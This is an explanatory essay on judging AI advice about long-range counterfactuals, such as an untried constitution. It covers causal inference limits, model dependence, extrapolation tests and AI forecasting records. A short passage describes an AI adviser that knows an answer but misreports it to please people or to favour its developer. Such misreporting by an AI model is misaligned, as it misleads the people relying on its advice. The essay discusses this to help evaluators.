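# Trusting AI Proposals About Distant Counterfactual Outcomes

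## What a distant counterfactual is and why it cannot be checked directly

A counterfactual outcome is what would happen, or would have happened, under a condition that does not hold. Doctors reason about such outcomes when they ask whether a patient would have lived longer under another treatment, and courts do so when they ask whether an injury would have occurred without the defendant's act. AI systems now do so too when people ask them for advice and they respond with a proposal, which suggests an action or policy and claims that certain things would follow. The evaluator is the person or group who must decide whether to believe the claim and act on it. Evaluators can often compare the claim with ground truth (the correct answer) within days or months. They cannot do this for a distant counterfactual, because its condition or its outcome lies far outside their data and experience.

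Suppose a country is replacing its constitution, and its assembly asks an AI system for a draft to vote on in the spring. The system proposes a constitution that no country has tried, under which every law lapses after twelve years unless a panel of citizens chosen by lot renews it. The system also predicts that after sixty years under this constitution, the society would be richer, less divided between regions, and organised partly around forms of association that have no name today. The prediction is detailed, and nothing in it is obviously wrong.

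### Conditioning and intervening

The system's description could be any of four claims. A forecast, P(B), gives the chance of an outcome B, such as prosperity in sixty years, without specifying a condition. A conditional forecast, P(B | A), gives the chance of B among the cases in which A turns out to hold, such as the chance of prosperity if we learn that the country adopted the draft constitution. A claim about an intervention, P(B | do(A)), gives the chance of B if someone brings A about. The effect of the intervention is the difference between that chance and the chance of B if A is left undone. A counterfactual in the strict sense starts from a known result and describes what would have happened under a different condition, such as whether a country that kept its old constitution and grew poor would have prospered under the draft.

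In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018), the computer scientist Judea Pearl ranks these questions, with association at the bottom, intervention above it and counterfactuals at the top. He argues that nobody can answer a question on one level without information from that level or a higher one. A shop cannot work out from sales records alone, however many it has, what would happen if it doubled its prices, because customers react to the new price, and earlier price rises came in other circumstances. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) summarises a later proof by Bareinboim and colleagues that, for almost all structural causal models (sets of equations for how each variable depends on the others), observational data do not determine the answers to interventional and counterfactual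 questions.

*Prediction Markets are Confounded* (Anders_H, 2015) gives an example small enough to work out by hand. American voters are choosing between Hillary Clinton and Jeb Bush, and they fear a nuclear attack by Kim Jong-un, whom a rival may overthrow. The world is in one of seven equally likely states, and Anders_H stipulates that in each of them, who wins the election has no effect on whether the attack happens.

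| | Clinton wins | Bush wins |
|---|---|---|
| Kim stays in power | 2 states, 1 with an attack | 2 states, 1 with an attack |
| Kim falls | 1 state, no attack | 2 states, no attack |

Clinton wins in three states, one of which contains an attack, so P(attack | Clinton) is 1/3. Bush wins in four, one of which contains an attack, so P(attack | Bush) is 1/4. These probabilities differ even though the choice of president has no effect on the chance of an attack. If someone intervened to make Clinton win in all seven states, two of the seven would contain an attack, and the same two would if the intervention made Bush win, so the chance is 2/7 either way. The gap between 1/3 and 1/4 comes entirely from Kim's hold on power, which is related to both the election and the attack. Statisticians call this confounding. A voter who mistook the gap for an effect of the president would choose Bush.

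Someone who knew that Kim's hold on power was the only common cause could recover the right number. Pearl gives the formula, P(Y | do(X)) = Σ P(Y | X, z) P(z), summing over the values z of the common cause. For Clinton this gives 1/2 × 4/7 + 0 × 3/7 = 2/7, and for Bush the same. The calculation assumes there is no other common cause. Pearl notes that in a three-variable case like this one the data can neither refute nor support the causal assumptions, so the answer is only as reliable as they are.

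The assembly has the same problem. Perhaps the countries most willing to adopt an unusual constitution are already peaceful and rich, in which case those that adopt it would probably prosper even if it did nothing. The decision can also reveal something about whoever makes it. In *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, Dynomight (2025) considers a president who declares a no-fly zone over a war. The declaration suggests that he is in an aggressive mood and may take other dangerous steps, so the chance of nuclear war given the declaration includes the risk from those steps as well as from the no-fly zone itself.

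The economist Robin Hanson, who proposed the scheme for governing by prediction markets that Dynomight criticizes, thinks the problem is manageable. In *Decision Selection Bias*, he replies that the conditional and causal estimates differ only when the decision rests on information that market prices lack. In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, he therefore proposes letting people with inside knowledge trade and announcing the timing of the decision shortly beforehand. He also suggests making a few decisions at random, since a random choice reveals nothing about the chooser. Dynomight does not accept that putting the market in charge removes the problem. Whoever is right about markets, randomizing does little for the assembly, because it makes only one decision.

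### One outcome per case

Randomised experiments are the usual way to deal with confounding, but even they don't let anyone observe a treatment's effect on a single unit. *Statistics and Causal Inference* (Holland, 1986) explains why using potential outcomes, a framework Holland credits to the statistician Donald Rubin. A unit u (a patient, say, or a country) that could receive either a treatment t or an alternative c has two potential outcomes, Yₜ(u) under the treatment and Y꜀(u) under the alternative. The effect of t on u is the difference Yₜ(u) − Y꜀(u). Nobody can observe both outcomes for the same unit, so nobody can observe the difference. Holland named this the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference.

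A textbook page, *Problem of causal inference*, illustrates the problem with a patient, Joyce, who lives another four years on the standard treatment but would have died after one year with a new surgery. Her doctors see how long she lives on the standard treatment, but they never learn how long she would have lived with the surgery. Before she has any treatment, they can see neither outcome, and the assembly is in the same position when it votes.

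Holland describes two ways to infer causal effects, each of which depends on assumptions that usually no one can test. His "scientific solution" assumes that a unit stays the same from one trial to the next. For example, a person who flicks a light switch and sees the lamp come on feels justified in concluding that it would otherwise have stayed off, because it was off a moment earlier and lamps do not ordinarily turn on by themselves. The inference would be much weaker if the lamp had been flickering all evening. The statistical solution estimates an average effect over many units, E(Yₜ) − E(Y꜀), rather than the effect on a single unit, by treating some units and leaving others untreated.

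Both methods work tolerably for aspirin, because headaches are common and similar to one another, but they work much worse for the constitution. After the country has spent sixty years under the draft, nobody can return it to its starting condition and keep the old constitution instead. The average requires a group of countries that have lived under the draft, and no country has yet. If one country adopts it, the group will have a single member, which chose the draft for its own reasons.

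### Distance from the data, in time and in concepts

Every causal claim involves an unobserved outcome, so the Fundamental Problem alone does not make a claim distant. The word covers three separate difficulties.

One is distance from the data. King and Zeng (2007), in *When Can History Be Our Guide?*, examined which hypothetical regime changes a large set of country records could help assess. The records could help assess what would have happened if Poland had become an autocracy in 1990, because some autocracies resembled Poland in other measured respects. They could not do this for Canada in 1996, because no autocracy resembled Canada closely enough. King and Zeng then supposed that all 4,039 country-years of autocracy had been full democracies. Only 17.6% of these imagined cases fell within the range of combinations that the data covered. Outside that range, models that fit the data equally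 well can give very different answers, which King and Zeng call model dependence. The untried constitution is presumably further from the data than the Canadian case, since the data at least include some autocracies.

Distance in time is a different matter. We don't know today whether there will be peace in a region two years from now, but as King and Zeng remark, the answer "will eventually become known", and any recorded forecast can then be scored. The same is partly true of the sixty-year horizon, because if the country adopts the draft, people alive in sixty years will see how it turned out.

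The remaining difficulty is that the outcome is far from the evaluators' concepts. The system's description includes forms of association that have no name today. An assembly in 1700 would have had similar trouble with an accurate description of a welfare state or a central bank. Its members could have followed each sentence and still had little idea what they were approving. More records of past constitutions would not have helped them much.

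Waiting can overcome only distance in time, and only if someone adopts the constitution first, because sixty years under the old one provide no direct evidence about the new one. Even then, waiting reveals Yₜ for that country but never Y꜀, so the assembly's successors will know what happened without knowing how much of it the constitution caused. The answer also arrives long after the vote. Waiting can reduce distance from the data if other countries experiment in the meantime, but it can also increase it. King and Zeng found that a move from partial to full democracy in Haiti lay within the data in the early to mid-1990s, but by 1996 conditions had deteriorated so far that the same question lay well outside. People may develop the missing concepts as they live with new institutions, but they will have grown up under the constitution, so their approval is not quite the approval that the assembly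 wanted before voting.

### Whether it would follow and whether it would be good

An evaluator has to judge both whether the proposal would produce the society it describes and whether that society would be a good one. It is possible to be right about one and wrong about the other. For example, the assembly might correctly believe that regional divisions would shrink but fail to see that this would happen because the smaller regions emptied.

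Hanson's scheme, futarchy, assigns the two judgements to different people. *Shall we vote on values, but bet on beliefs?* (Hanson, 2013) proposes that voters say what they want through representatives, who oversee the measurement of national welfare after the fact, while speculators bet on which policies would raise it. Hanson told the podcast Clearer Thinking that democracy combines a system for aggregating values with one for aggregating information, and that he would reform only the second. This division is attractive for AI advice too, because it lets people defer to a system on facts without letting it decide what they value.

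Separating values from beliefs gets harder as the outcome gets more distant. Dynomight lists whether the two are "somehow inseparable" among the standing disputes about futarchy. To vote on a measure of welfare, people must know in advance which features of the outcome matter. With an unfamiliar society, they may learn this only from the description, and whoever writes the description decides what to mention. Who does the measuring also matters, because in sixty years the officials who assess national welfare will owe their posts to the constitution they are assessing.

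### Three ways for a claim to fail

The AI system may not know what the society would be like in sixty years, but it can produce a fluent account whether or not anything in its training bears on the question. Rob Wiblin, interviewing the researcher Carl Shulman for 80,000 Hours, raised the sceptic's worry that some social questions may be unanswerable, at any level of intelligence, without experiments that nobody can run. Shulman replied that some people already forecast such matters better than others do, so at least part of the answer must be knowable. That seems right for elections and epidemics, but it is less clear that it applies to the constitution.

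The system may also know the answer and misreport it, because its training rewarded agreeable answers or because someone profits from the error. In Shulman's example, a government asks ChatGPT how to regulate AI companies and receives a recommendation very favourable to the company that built ChatGPT. The advice might be correct, but the government would still have reason to doubt it.

The evaluator can also misunderstand a true report. Suppose the system uses "less divided between regions" to mean that average incomes converge. Members of the assembly who take it to mean political harmony will vote for an outcome the system did not predict, even though no one has lied and the prediction may come true.

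These failures call for different remedies: better data or models for ignorance, incentives or inspection of the system's internals for misreporting, and clearer explanation for misunderstanding. But the assembly sees the same page of text in every case, and experience with an adviser does not reliably reveal that something is wrong. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found in four experiments that participants matched their reliance to the quality of an AI adviser only when the experimenters told them the correct answers. Without that feedback, a model that had been wrong on every earlier trial persuaded people as well as one that had always been right. The experimenters could have disclosed the answers to their questions at any time, but nobody could do so for the constitution.

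### Six views of what could justify belief

One view, from statistics, is that the data cannot answer some questions, whatever model is used. A more hopeful view is that a system with a good record on questions that can be checked has earned some trust on the rest. Advocates of consistency tests and carefully designed rewards look for evidence in how a system's answers fit together. For instance, *Better Think Thrice* (Lin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) has a language model change a premise and then change it back, to see whether the original answer returns. Supporters of debate would have two AI systems argue for opposing answers before a weaker judge. Imitative generalisation would have AI search for background assumptions that people find plausible and that fit the data, and people would then make the prediction under those assumptions. Another view is that researchers should read out what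 the system itself represents as true. Some object to the whole undertaking because they think people should not choose among distant outcomes by inspecting them.

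## The case that the data cannot answer the question

An analyst with American data could reasonably estimate how far a president's approval would fall if inflation rose by two percentage points. She could also use the same equation to calculate a figure for a rise of 200 points. King and Zeng use this contrast in *The Dangers of Extreme Counterfactuals* (2006) to introduce the problem of model dependence.

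She cannot see this from the usual statistics. Her confidence interval is wider for 200 points than for two, but she computes it by assuming that the equation is right, and she cannot check that assumption so far out. Looking for a better equation would not help, because there are no observations at that distance to fit it to.

### How far two good models can disagree

King and Zeng prove a limit on how far two models can diverge. Let g₁ and g₂ be models that predict an outcome, such as national income, from a set of measured characteristics x. They fit the data about equally well, so they give nearly the same prediction at X*, a point at the centre of the data:

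|g₁(X*) − g₂(X*)| ≈ 0

The proof also assumes that neither model changes faster than some fixed rate, which mathematicians call the Lipschitz condition. If L₁ and L₂ are the steepest slopes of the two models anywhere between the data and x, then:

|g₁(x) − g₁(X*)| ≤ L₁ · |x − X*|

|g₂(x) − g₂(X*)| ≤ L₂ · |x − X*|

Adding and subtracting the predictions at the centre gives another way to write the disagreement at x:

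g₁(x) − g₂(x) = [g₁(x) − g₁(X*)] − [g₂(x) − g₂(X*)] + [g₁(X*) − g₂(X*)]

The opening two brackets are the distances that the models move between the centre and x, and the last bracket is their disagreement at the centre. The size of a sum is never greater than the sum of the sizes, so:

|g₁(x) − g₂(x)| ≤ (L₁ + L₂) · |x − X*| + |g₁(X*) − g₂(X*)| ≈ (L₁ + L₂) · |x − X*|

The largest possible disagreement therefore grows in proportion to the distance from the data. For example, suppose the data run from x = 0 to x = 10 and the models are g₁(x) = x and g₂(x) = x + 0.004x(x − 10).

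| x | g₁(x) | g₂(x) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 4.9 | 0.1 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 50 | 50 | 58 | 8 |
| 100 | 100 | 136 | 36 |

Within the range of the data, the models never differ by more than 0.1, which ordinary measurement error could easily hide. At x = 100 they differ by 36, and the analyst could not tell from any observation between 0 and 10 which model to believe.

The theorem gives only an upper bound on how much two models can differ, so they may still agree far from the data. In the example, the slope of g₁ is always 1 and the slope of g₂ rises to 1.76 at x = 100, so with X* = 5 the bound there is about 262. The actual gap is much smaller because both models rise, while the bound allows for one rising and the other falling. King and Zeng write that distant inferences are "more likely" to be model dependent, which is a reasonable expectation but does not follow from the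 proof.

Agreement between models is not very reassuring either. If every analyst favours straight lines, their predictions for x = 100 will match but may all be wrong. The Lipschitz condition also excludes sudden jumps, so the bound does not cover a society that stays stable up to some threshold and then collapses.

### Measuring the distance

To apply the theorem, an analyst needs to know how far her question lies from the data. With one variable this is easy, because anything between the smallest and largest observed values is interpolation and anything beyond them is extrapolation. With more variables, King and Zeng use the convex hull, the smallest convex set containing all the data points. For two variables, they suggest imagining the points as nails in a cork board and the hull as a rubber band stretched around them.

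A point is in the hull if it is a weighted average of observed points, with weights that are never negative and add up to one. Statisticians had long known the idea but rarely used it with more than eight or nine variables, because constructing the hull took too much computation. King and Zeng found that they could skip constructing it and use a standard linear-programming routine to look for suitable weights, which takes seconds even with many variables.

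A question can fail this test even when each of its values appears in the data. Suppose the data contain only rich democracies and poor autocracies. A rich autocracy lies outside the hull, because a weighted average is fully autocratic only if every country in it is an autocracy, and all the autocracies in the data are poor.

The hull test gives only a yes or a no. For a graded measure, King and Zeng use one developed by the statistician J. C. Gower. For each of K variables, it takes the gap between two cases and divides it by rₖ, the range of that variable in the data. It then averages the results:

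G² = (1/K) Σ |xᵢₖ − xⱼₖ| / rₖ

For instance, two countries that differ by 20% of the range on one variable and 40% on another are 0.3 apart. As a rule of thumb, King and Zeng count an observation as near a counterfactual if it is closer than the average distance between pairs of observations. This measure also detects counterfactuals that the hull test misses because they lie inside the hull but in a large empty region of it.

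### What the democracy data could support

King and Zeng applied both tests to their country records, which cover type of government, trade openness, infant mortality, population density, military share of the population and legislative effectiveness. They reversed the type of government in each of the 5,814 country-years of full democracy or autocracy. Only 28.4% of the resulting counterfactuals fell inside the hull. They also tested changes to and from partial democracy.

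| Imagined change | Country-years | Inside the hull | Average share of data nearby |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full democracy to autocracy | 1,775 | 53.1% | 5.5% |
| Autocracy to full democracy | 4,039 | 17.6% | 2.4% |
| Partial democracy to autocracy | 1,376 | 80.5% | 12.3% |
| Autocracy to partial democracy | 4,039 | 61.8% | 4.2% |

The data were a much better guide to smaller changes. There is more historical evidence about autocracies that open up partway than about autocracies that become full democracies, and an assembly considering a modest reform would similarly have more evidence to go on than one considering an untried constitution.

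The results for individual cases look sensible. The counterfactual of Hungary as a full democracy in 1989 lies inside the hull, like the Polish case, and about a quarter of the data lies within 0.1 of it. The counterfactual of Saudi Arabia as a full democracy in 1996 lies outside, like the Canadian case, and essentially no country-year comes within 0.1 of it.

Neither test uses the outcome, so these results apply equally to studies of war, growth or anything else that uses the same explanatory variables. The results do depend on which variables the analyst chooses. She can bring more counterfactuals into the hull by dropping some, but if she drops a common cause, she brings back the confounding she was trying to remove. Passing the tests therefore does not show that an answer is right.

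Model dependence can also change practical advice. Michael Doyle and Nicholas Sambanis studied 124 civil wars and concluded in 2000 that United Nations peace operations help to secure peace. In *Detecting Model Dependence in Statistical Inference* (2007), King and Zeng added one term to the model behind that conclusion, which let the effect of an operation vary with the length of the war. Operations were most effective after short wars in the original model, but in the altered model they were most effective after ten-year wars and had no statistically significant effect after short ones. On average, only 1.3% of the observations lay near the counterfactuals.

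Sambanis and Doyle replied that their own model fitted better and that the two models did not have opposite policy implications. King and Zeng answered that their critics had computed fourteen measures of fit and reported only the most favourable one. They claim only that the data cannot show which of the two models is correct, not that the altered model is.

### A dispute over the hull test

In *A Comment on Diagnostic Tools for Counterfactual Inference* (2008), Sambanis and Alexander Michaelides argued that the hull test is too severe. They simulated experiments with randomly assigned treatment. The treated and untreated groups came from the same population, so comparing them should have been safe. Yet the test put many of the counterfactuals outside the hull, especially when samples were small or there were many variables. They proposed counting an inference as extrapolation only if it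 concerns values that the population could not produce.

In *Empirical versus Theoretical Claims about Extreme Counterfactuals*, King and Zeng (2009) replied that analysts almost never know the population. They imagine a sample with observations only at 0, 1 and 3. If the analyst assumes a Poisson distribution, which can produce any whole number from zero upwards, a prediction at 200 is not an extrapolation under the proposed definition. If she assumes a normal distribution, no prediction is an extrapolation.

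King and Zeng also explained the simulated results differently. Ten variables with ten levels each have 10¹⁰ combinations, and a thousand observations leave almost all of them empty. When they reran the simulation, they found that the average distance to the nearest comparable case grew as the sample shrank and the number of variables increased. In their view, the test correctly failed more counterfactuals because the evidence was further away.

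A related charge, raised in an earlier exchange, was that small data sets always fail the hull test. King and Zeng checked this on data from an experiment about attitudes to trade. With all 942 observations, 98.7% of the counterfactuals fell inside the hull, and with a random sample of 122 observations, 78.7% still did. So sample size alone does not determine the result, though experimental data with a few simple variables are an easy case.

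The reply defends the test well as a measure of how much evidence lies near the question, but it does not show that answers outside the hull are wrong. King and Zeng concede that their test may be too conservative for someone who knows the population and the form of the model, and knows that the model still holds at the new point, but nobody knows these things about the draft constitution.

### When more data would not help

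A larger sample can fill gaps between observations, but it cannot by itself show what an intervention would do, as with the shop's sales records. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2021) prove this in general for structural causal models in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*. Such a model has equations and a probability distribution over unobserved background variables, which together determine the answers on all three of Pearl's levels.

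For a given model, a higher level "collapses" to a lower one if every other model with the same lower-level answers also has the same higher-level answers. Perfect lower-level data would then settle every higher-level question. *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) formally restates the causal hierarchy theorem, which holds that the models for which this happens have measure zero. A model drawn at random from the whole space would therefore have probability zero of being one of them.

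*A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (Ibeling and Icard, 2021) gives a two-variable example that can be read as a drug trial. Half the patients recover only if they take the drug, and the other half recover only if they do not. In a randomised trial, half the treated patients and half the untreated patients recover, so the drug seems to do nothing. The results would be the same if the drug had no effect on anyone and half the patients recovered anyway, yet in the first case the drug determines whether each patient recovers. Repeating the trial with a million patients would not distinguish the two cases because, as Pearl points out, nobody can re-run it on the treated patients without the drug.

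Ibeling and Icard also prove that statistical evidence cannot verify any assumption strong enough to justify such inferences in general. Knowing the order of the variables in time does not remove the problem.

Bareinboim and colleagues note that more computing power does not remove the limit of observational data. A very capable AI system with only such data would face the same limit as a person. In practice, AI systems also learn from reports of experiments and from scientific theories.

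Under the theorem, lower-level data almost never settle every higher-level question, but a causal assumption can make a particular question answerable. In the election example, it was enough to assume that Kim's hold on power was the only common cause. The assembly would need similar assumptions about a system of government that nobody has seen working.

### When knowing the mechanism would not help

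Even someone who knew the mechanism exactly might be unable to predict the outcome. In a chaotic system, small differences in the starting state grow exponentially. Two copies that start a distance δ apart are about δe^(λt) apart after time t, where λ is a positive number called the Lyapunov exponent. If Δ is the largest error that the forecaster can tolerate, her forecast is useful for a time of about:

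T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ)

Small errors can grow quickly even under a simple rule, such as doubling a number between 0 and 1 and dropping any whole part, so that 0.6 becomes 0.2. An error of one millionth in the starting number doubles at each step and exceeds half the full range after 19 steps. Measuring the starting number a thousand times more precisely delays this by only about ten steps.

Averages can be predictable even when individual paths are not. Under the doubling rule, the long-run average is 1/2 for almost every starting number. Similarly, a meteorologist can be confident that July will be warmer than January in Paris sixty years from now, even though she cannot say whether it will rain there on a given day.

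It is unclear how chaotic societies are. The weather on polling day might decide a close election, whereas the number of forty-year-olds in twenty years depends largely on births that have already happened. If chaos matters for the constitution, it probably counts most against the detailed parts of the prediction. Many different histories could lead to a richer society, but perhaps only a few would lead to the particular forms of association the system predicts.

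### Theory as a guide

The best answer to these arguments is that people sometimes correctly predict things far outside their data. Voyager 2 reached Neptune in 1989 by a route that no spacecraft had flown before. Its engineers relied on laws of motion that had passed many tests elsewhere, and they had good reason to think those laws covered the forces that mattered. Bareinboim and colleagues make an exception for cases like this, where scientists have worked out the mechanisms themselves, as in Newtonian physics, and can compute the answers to causal questions directly.

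The political scientist James Morrow made a similar point in response to King and Zeng. He recalled a college friend who used to theorise about what the universe, and his car, would look like if light travelled at 30 miles per hour. That question would fail any test of distance from the data, but Morrow thought the answer credible because it relied on a well-supported theory. King and Zeng agreed that theory can be a guide, as long as researchers do not present its conclusions as historical evidence. They added that physicists had since slowed light to 38 miles per hour. But the experiment slowed light only inside a special medium, so it did not test what would happen in a universe where light always travels at that speed.

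Political theories seldom do as well as physical ones. King and Zeng observe that few political theories derive an exact functional form from principles that nobody disputes. They suggest using a theory to make new predictions closer to the data, and checking those. The assembly could do some of this by splitting the draft into parts. Some legislatures have passed laws that expire unless renewed, and some governments have consulted panels of citizens chosen by lot. Their records are evidence about each part, but the assembly would still need a theory of how the parts work together when they govern every law in a country.

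### Extrapolation with many variables

Another objection is that the hull test proves too much, because with enough variables almost every new case is an extrapolation. To be in the hull, a new case must at least lie between the smallest and largest observed values on every variable. If it comes from the same continuous distribution as n earlier cases, the chance of this on one variable is (n − 1)/(n + 1). With k independent variables, the chance is:

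((n − 1)/(n + 1))ᵏ

Suppose there are 1,000 earlier cases, each described by 3,000 independent variables. A new case from the same distribution has about a 0.25% chance of falling within the range of the earlier cases on every variable. Its chance of falling inside their convex hull, the smallest convex region that contains them all, is lower still. Yet a small colour photograph has about 3,000 pixel values, and image classifiers often label new photographs correctly, so predictions outside the hull can still be accurate.

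Part of the explanation is that pixel values are not independent, and a classifier can combine them into fewer features on which new photographs resemble old ones. An AI system might likewise find features on which an untried constitution resembles familiar institutions. But the new photographs in such tests usually come from the same source as the old ones, as in the situation Sambanis and Michaelides simulated. The draft does not come from the process that produced past constitutions. Researchers can also check a classifier's features against correct labels, but the assembly has no correct answers for checking the system's features.

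### Bounds in place of answers

An evaluator can also ask for a range of answers instead of a single one. The economist Charles Manski developed this approach, called partial identification. It starts with the range that the data allow without further assumptions, then shows how much each assumption narrows it.

Suppose 40% of countries have adopted some reform, and 80% of those are at peace, compared with 50% of the others. If every country had adopted the reform, the share at peace would include the 32% of all countries that adopted it and are at peace. Nobody knows how the 60% that did not adopt it would have fared, so the share would lie somewhere between 32% and 92%. By the same reasoning, if no country had adopted it, the share at peace would lie between 30% and 70%. The effect of the reform is therefore somewhere between −38 and +62 percentage points.

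This range is wide, but half as wide as the range without data, which runs from −100 to +100. If the evaluator assumes that the reform never causes a war, the lower end rises to zero, and she can see exactly how much of her conclusion comes from that assumption.

No country has adopted the draft constitution, so without assumptions the chance of a good outcome under it could be anything from 0 to 1. Assuming limits on how fast outcomes can change would narrow this range, but it would bring back the problem that King and Zeng describe. In the example with two models, someone might see that both slopes stay close to 1 within the data and assume that the true slope is always between 0.9 and 1.2. Starting from 10 at x = 10, she would put the answer at x = 100 between 91 and 118, but if g₂ were the true model, the answer would be 136.

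## The case for trusting a record on questions that can be checked

King and Zeng judge a claim by how much data lies near it, but people more often judge the person making it. A town council might ask an engineer whether a bridge would survive a flood larger than any on record. The council cannot check her answer, but it can learn that she has assessed forty other bridges and that they behaved as she predicted. Without following her calculations, it infers that her method works and that she is using it again.

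AI systems could earn this kind of trust more thoroughly than an engineer can. Suppose an adviser makes 20 predictions with 80% confidence, and 16 come true. With only 20 predictions, chance typically moves the success rate by about nine percentage points either way (√(0.8 × 0.2/20)). With 2,000, it moves the rate by less than one point. Few engineers assess 2,000 bridges in a lifetime, but an AI system can answer 2,000 questions in a day. Developers can also repeat a test without the system remembering earlier attempts. Startups give their systems snapshots of old data and re-run the same past questions with different instructions, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

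### From near questions to far ones

In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Shulman emphasizes rules of reasoning, such as fixing a hypothesis before looking at the data, or asking whether an argument would still seem good if it favoured the other political party. Researchers would have AI systems follow different sets of rules on questions with known answers, and keep the set that did best. Shulman wants that set to be small and simple, because a long enough list of rules could contain the answers. Researchers would also train a system to get false answers past the rules, and strengthen the rules until it could no longer do so. They would then apply the surviving rules to harder topics, including philosophy.

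Shulman's precedent comes from science. By his account, only about half the results in prestigious journals hold up when other researchers repeat the study, but results hold up about as well as they should when the journal commits, before anyone has seen the data, to publishing the study. Readers who know this have some reason to believe such a study even if nobody has repeated it.

In Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024), Lukas Finnveden describes how short-range forecasts could help people judge long-range ones. AI systems can write and score so many questions about tomorrow's news that training could give them rules of thumb nobody can put into words. Events one to twelve months away provide too little data for that, but enough to compare styles of reasoning. Beyond about a year, Finnveden expects no answers to train on, so people would have to judge the forecasts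 themselves. They would use the one-to-twelve-month questions as a "lab" to learn which arguments deserve their approval.

People must therefore be able to understand the lab's results. A finding that arguments from analogy do badly could help the assembly judge a claim about the constitution. A 100,000-word prompt that happens to produce good forecasts could not help it do so, because nobody would know why the prompt worked or when it would stop working.

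### Scoring a forecast

The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score. If a forecaster gives an event probability p, and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, her score on that question is (p − o)². Her overall score is the average over all her questions. Zero is perfect, 1 is the worst possible, and anyone can get 0.25 by always answering 50%.

Calibration is a separate property. A forecaster is calibrated if events happen 80% of the time when she gives them an 80% chance, and likewise for every other probability. Suppose ten reforms go to a vote, five with strong support in the polls and five with weak support. Four of the popular reforms pass, and so does one of the unpopular ones.

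| Forecaster | Popular reforms | Unpopular reforms | Brier score | Calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 50% | 50% | 0.25 | Yes |
| Ben | 80% | 20% | 0.16 | Yes |
| Cleo | 100% | 0% | 0.20 | No |

Ben misses by 0.2 on eight reforms and by 0.8 on two, so his score is (8 × 0.04 + 2 × 0.64)/10 = 0.16. Ana is calibrated because half the reforms passed, but her forecasts don't help predict which ones. Cleo separates the reforms as well as Ben does but scores worse because of overconfidence.

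The Brier score also rewards honesty. A forecaster who believes that the chance is q but reports p expects to score:

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

A forecaster graded by the Brier score, the squared difference between her forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if not), expects the lowest and therefore best score when she reports the probability she believes. If she believes 70% and reports 90%, she expects a score of 0.25 instead of 0.21. This incentive works only if somebody will eventually score the question.

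A system can have a good average record and still be weak in one subject. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions from four forecasting platforms. The forecasts generally matched how often events happened, but they were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas. The assembly would want to see a system's record on political institutions separately from its record on sport.

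### How accurate AI forecasters are now

ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. Its questions are about events that have not yet happened, so no system can have had access to the answers. Some questions come from prediction markets and similar platforms, and a program generates the others from data series such as share prices. The Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* put superforecasters 0.017 Brier points ahead of the best AI system and projected that AI would match them in November 2026.

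*AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published by the Forecasting Research Institute in July 2026, reports that the leading system, from the company Cassi AI, was the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions. A test of whether Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate gave a p-value of 0.41, so the data are compatible with equality but do not prove it. The institute regards the results as better evidence of parity than of AI superiority. It ranks a new system 50 days after the system submits its forecasts, so a new entry's rank is based on events in those seven weeks.

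The evidence for the human side of this comparison is weaker. The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024. The latest systems answered different questions, and the institute adjusts the scores for difficulty. *The copier line*, an analysis of the benchmark's code, finds that the human score rests on 57 market questions and 521 data-series questions. The two groups count equally, so each market question has about nine times the weight of a data-series question.

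Warren Hatch of Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, wants a new contest. In *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting*, he objects that the human forecasts are old and that the questions have changed. A superforecaster quoted in Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* says that with enough entries, one will pass by chance. If 20 independent systems each had a 5% chance of passing by luck, there would be a 64% chance that at least one passed. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the result, but the objections are reasonable. The institute has planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

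The forecasting platform Metaculus avoids the problem by giving people and AI systems the same questions at the same time. In spring 2026, it scored AI systems on 297 questions about events between January and May, and ten professional forecasters answered 99 of them. Metaculus compared the professionals' combined forecasts with the combined forecasts of the ten best AI systems, on a scale where zero means equal performance. The AI team scored −1.25 (95% confidence interval −4.87 to 2.37), compared with −20.03 a year earlier. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the gap narrowed further to −0.26, a difference that chance could easily produce (p = 0.935).

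Individual professionals still have an edge over AI systems. Nine of the ten professionals beat every AI system in the spring, and four did so in the summer. An AI system won the open summer tournament, the Metaculus Cup. But in Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), a forecaster who works with one of the competing companies compares such wins to exhibition matches.

On questions that resolve within weeks or months, then, the best AI systems are roughly as accurate as the best people. *Agentic Forecasting using Sequential Bayesian Updating of Linguistic Beliefs* tested leading methods on 400 past ForecastBench questions against a baseline that used no language model. The baseline repeated the crowd's estimate or, for data series, relied on past frequencies. Only the paper's own method beat it significantly. If much of the other systems' accuracy comes from using crowd estimates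 and past frequencies well, their records are weak evidence of how accurate they would be on questions about the constitution, where neither exists.

### Testing on the past

Nobody can score a sixty-year forecast made today until 2086. Backtesting shortens the wait by asking a model whose training data stop at an earlier date about events since then. Shulman imagines giving a system only the data available in 1900 and seeing whether it could foresee quantum mechanics. Finnveden would like competent models that have seen nothing from the last three, thirty or even three hundred years. For the longer periods, developers would need a great deal of artificial text, probably written by today's models, which would have to keep their knowledge of later events out of it.

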